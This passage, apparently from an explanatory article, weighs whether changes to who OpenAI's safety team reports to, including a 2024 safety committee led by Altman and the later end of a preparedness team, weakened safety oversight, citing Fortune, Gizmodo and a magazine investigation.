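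It is also unclear whether safety was better protected when the safety team reported to Altman. In May 2024 OpenAI put him in charge of a new safety committee with two other board members, and Roth questioned in *OpenAI has a new safety team* how safe that would be. Two weeks after the March memo, Fortune (2026) discussed a long magazine investigation in which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz asked whether Altman cared about AI safety at all or had used the subject to attract money and researchers. The investigation drew partly on notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main competitor, and Fortune said that much of it had appeared elsewhere. Anyone who accepts the investigation's picture of Altman has less reason to worry that he handed the safety team to Chen.

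Gizmodo offered a charitable explanation for the July changes, that the industry is young and the points at which a model needs checking keep changing. It found no direct evidence for a less charitable one. The end of the preparedness team later that month fits both explanations, because its senior staff continued the work in other teams. Reporting lines alone don't show which explanation is right. A record of how often the safety team delayed or changed releases before and after March would help, but OpenAI has not published one.
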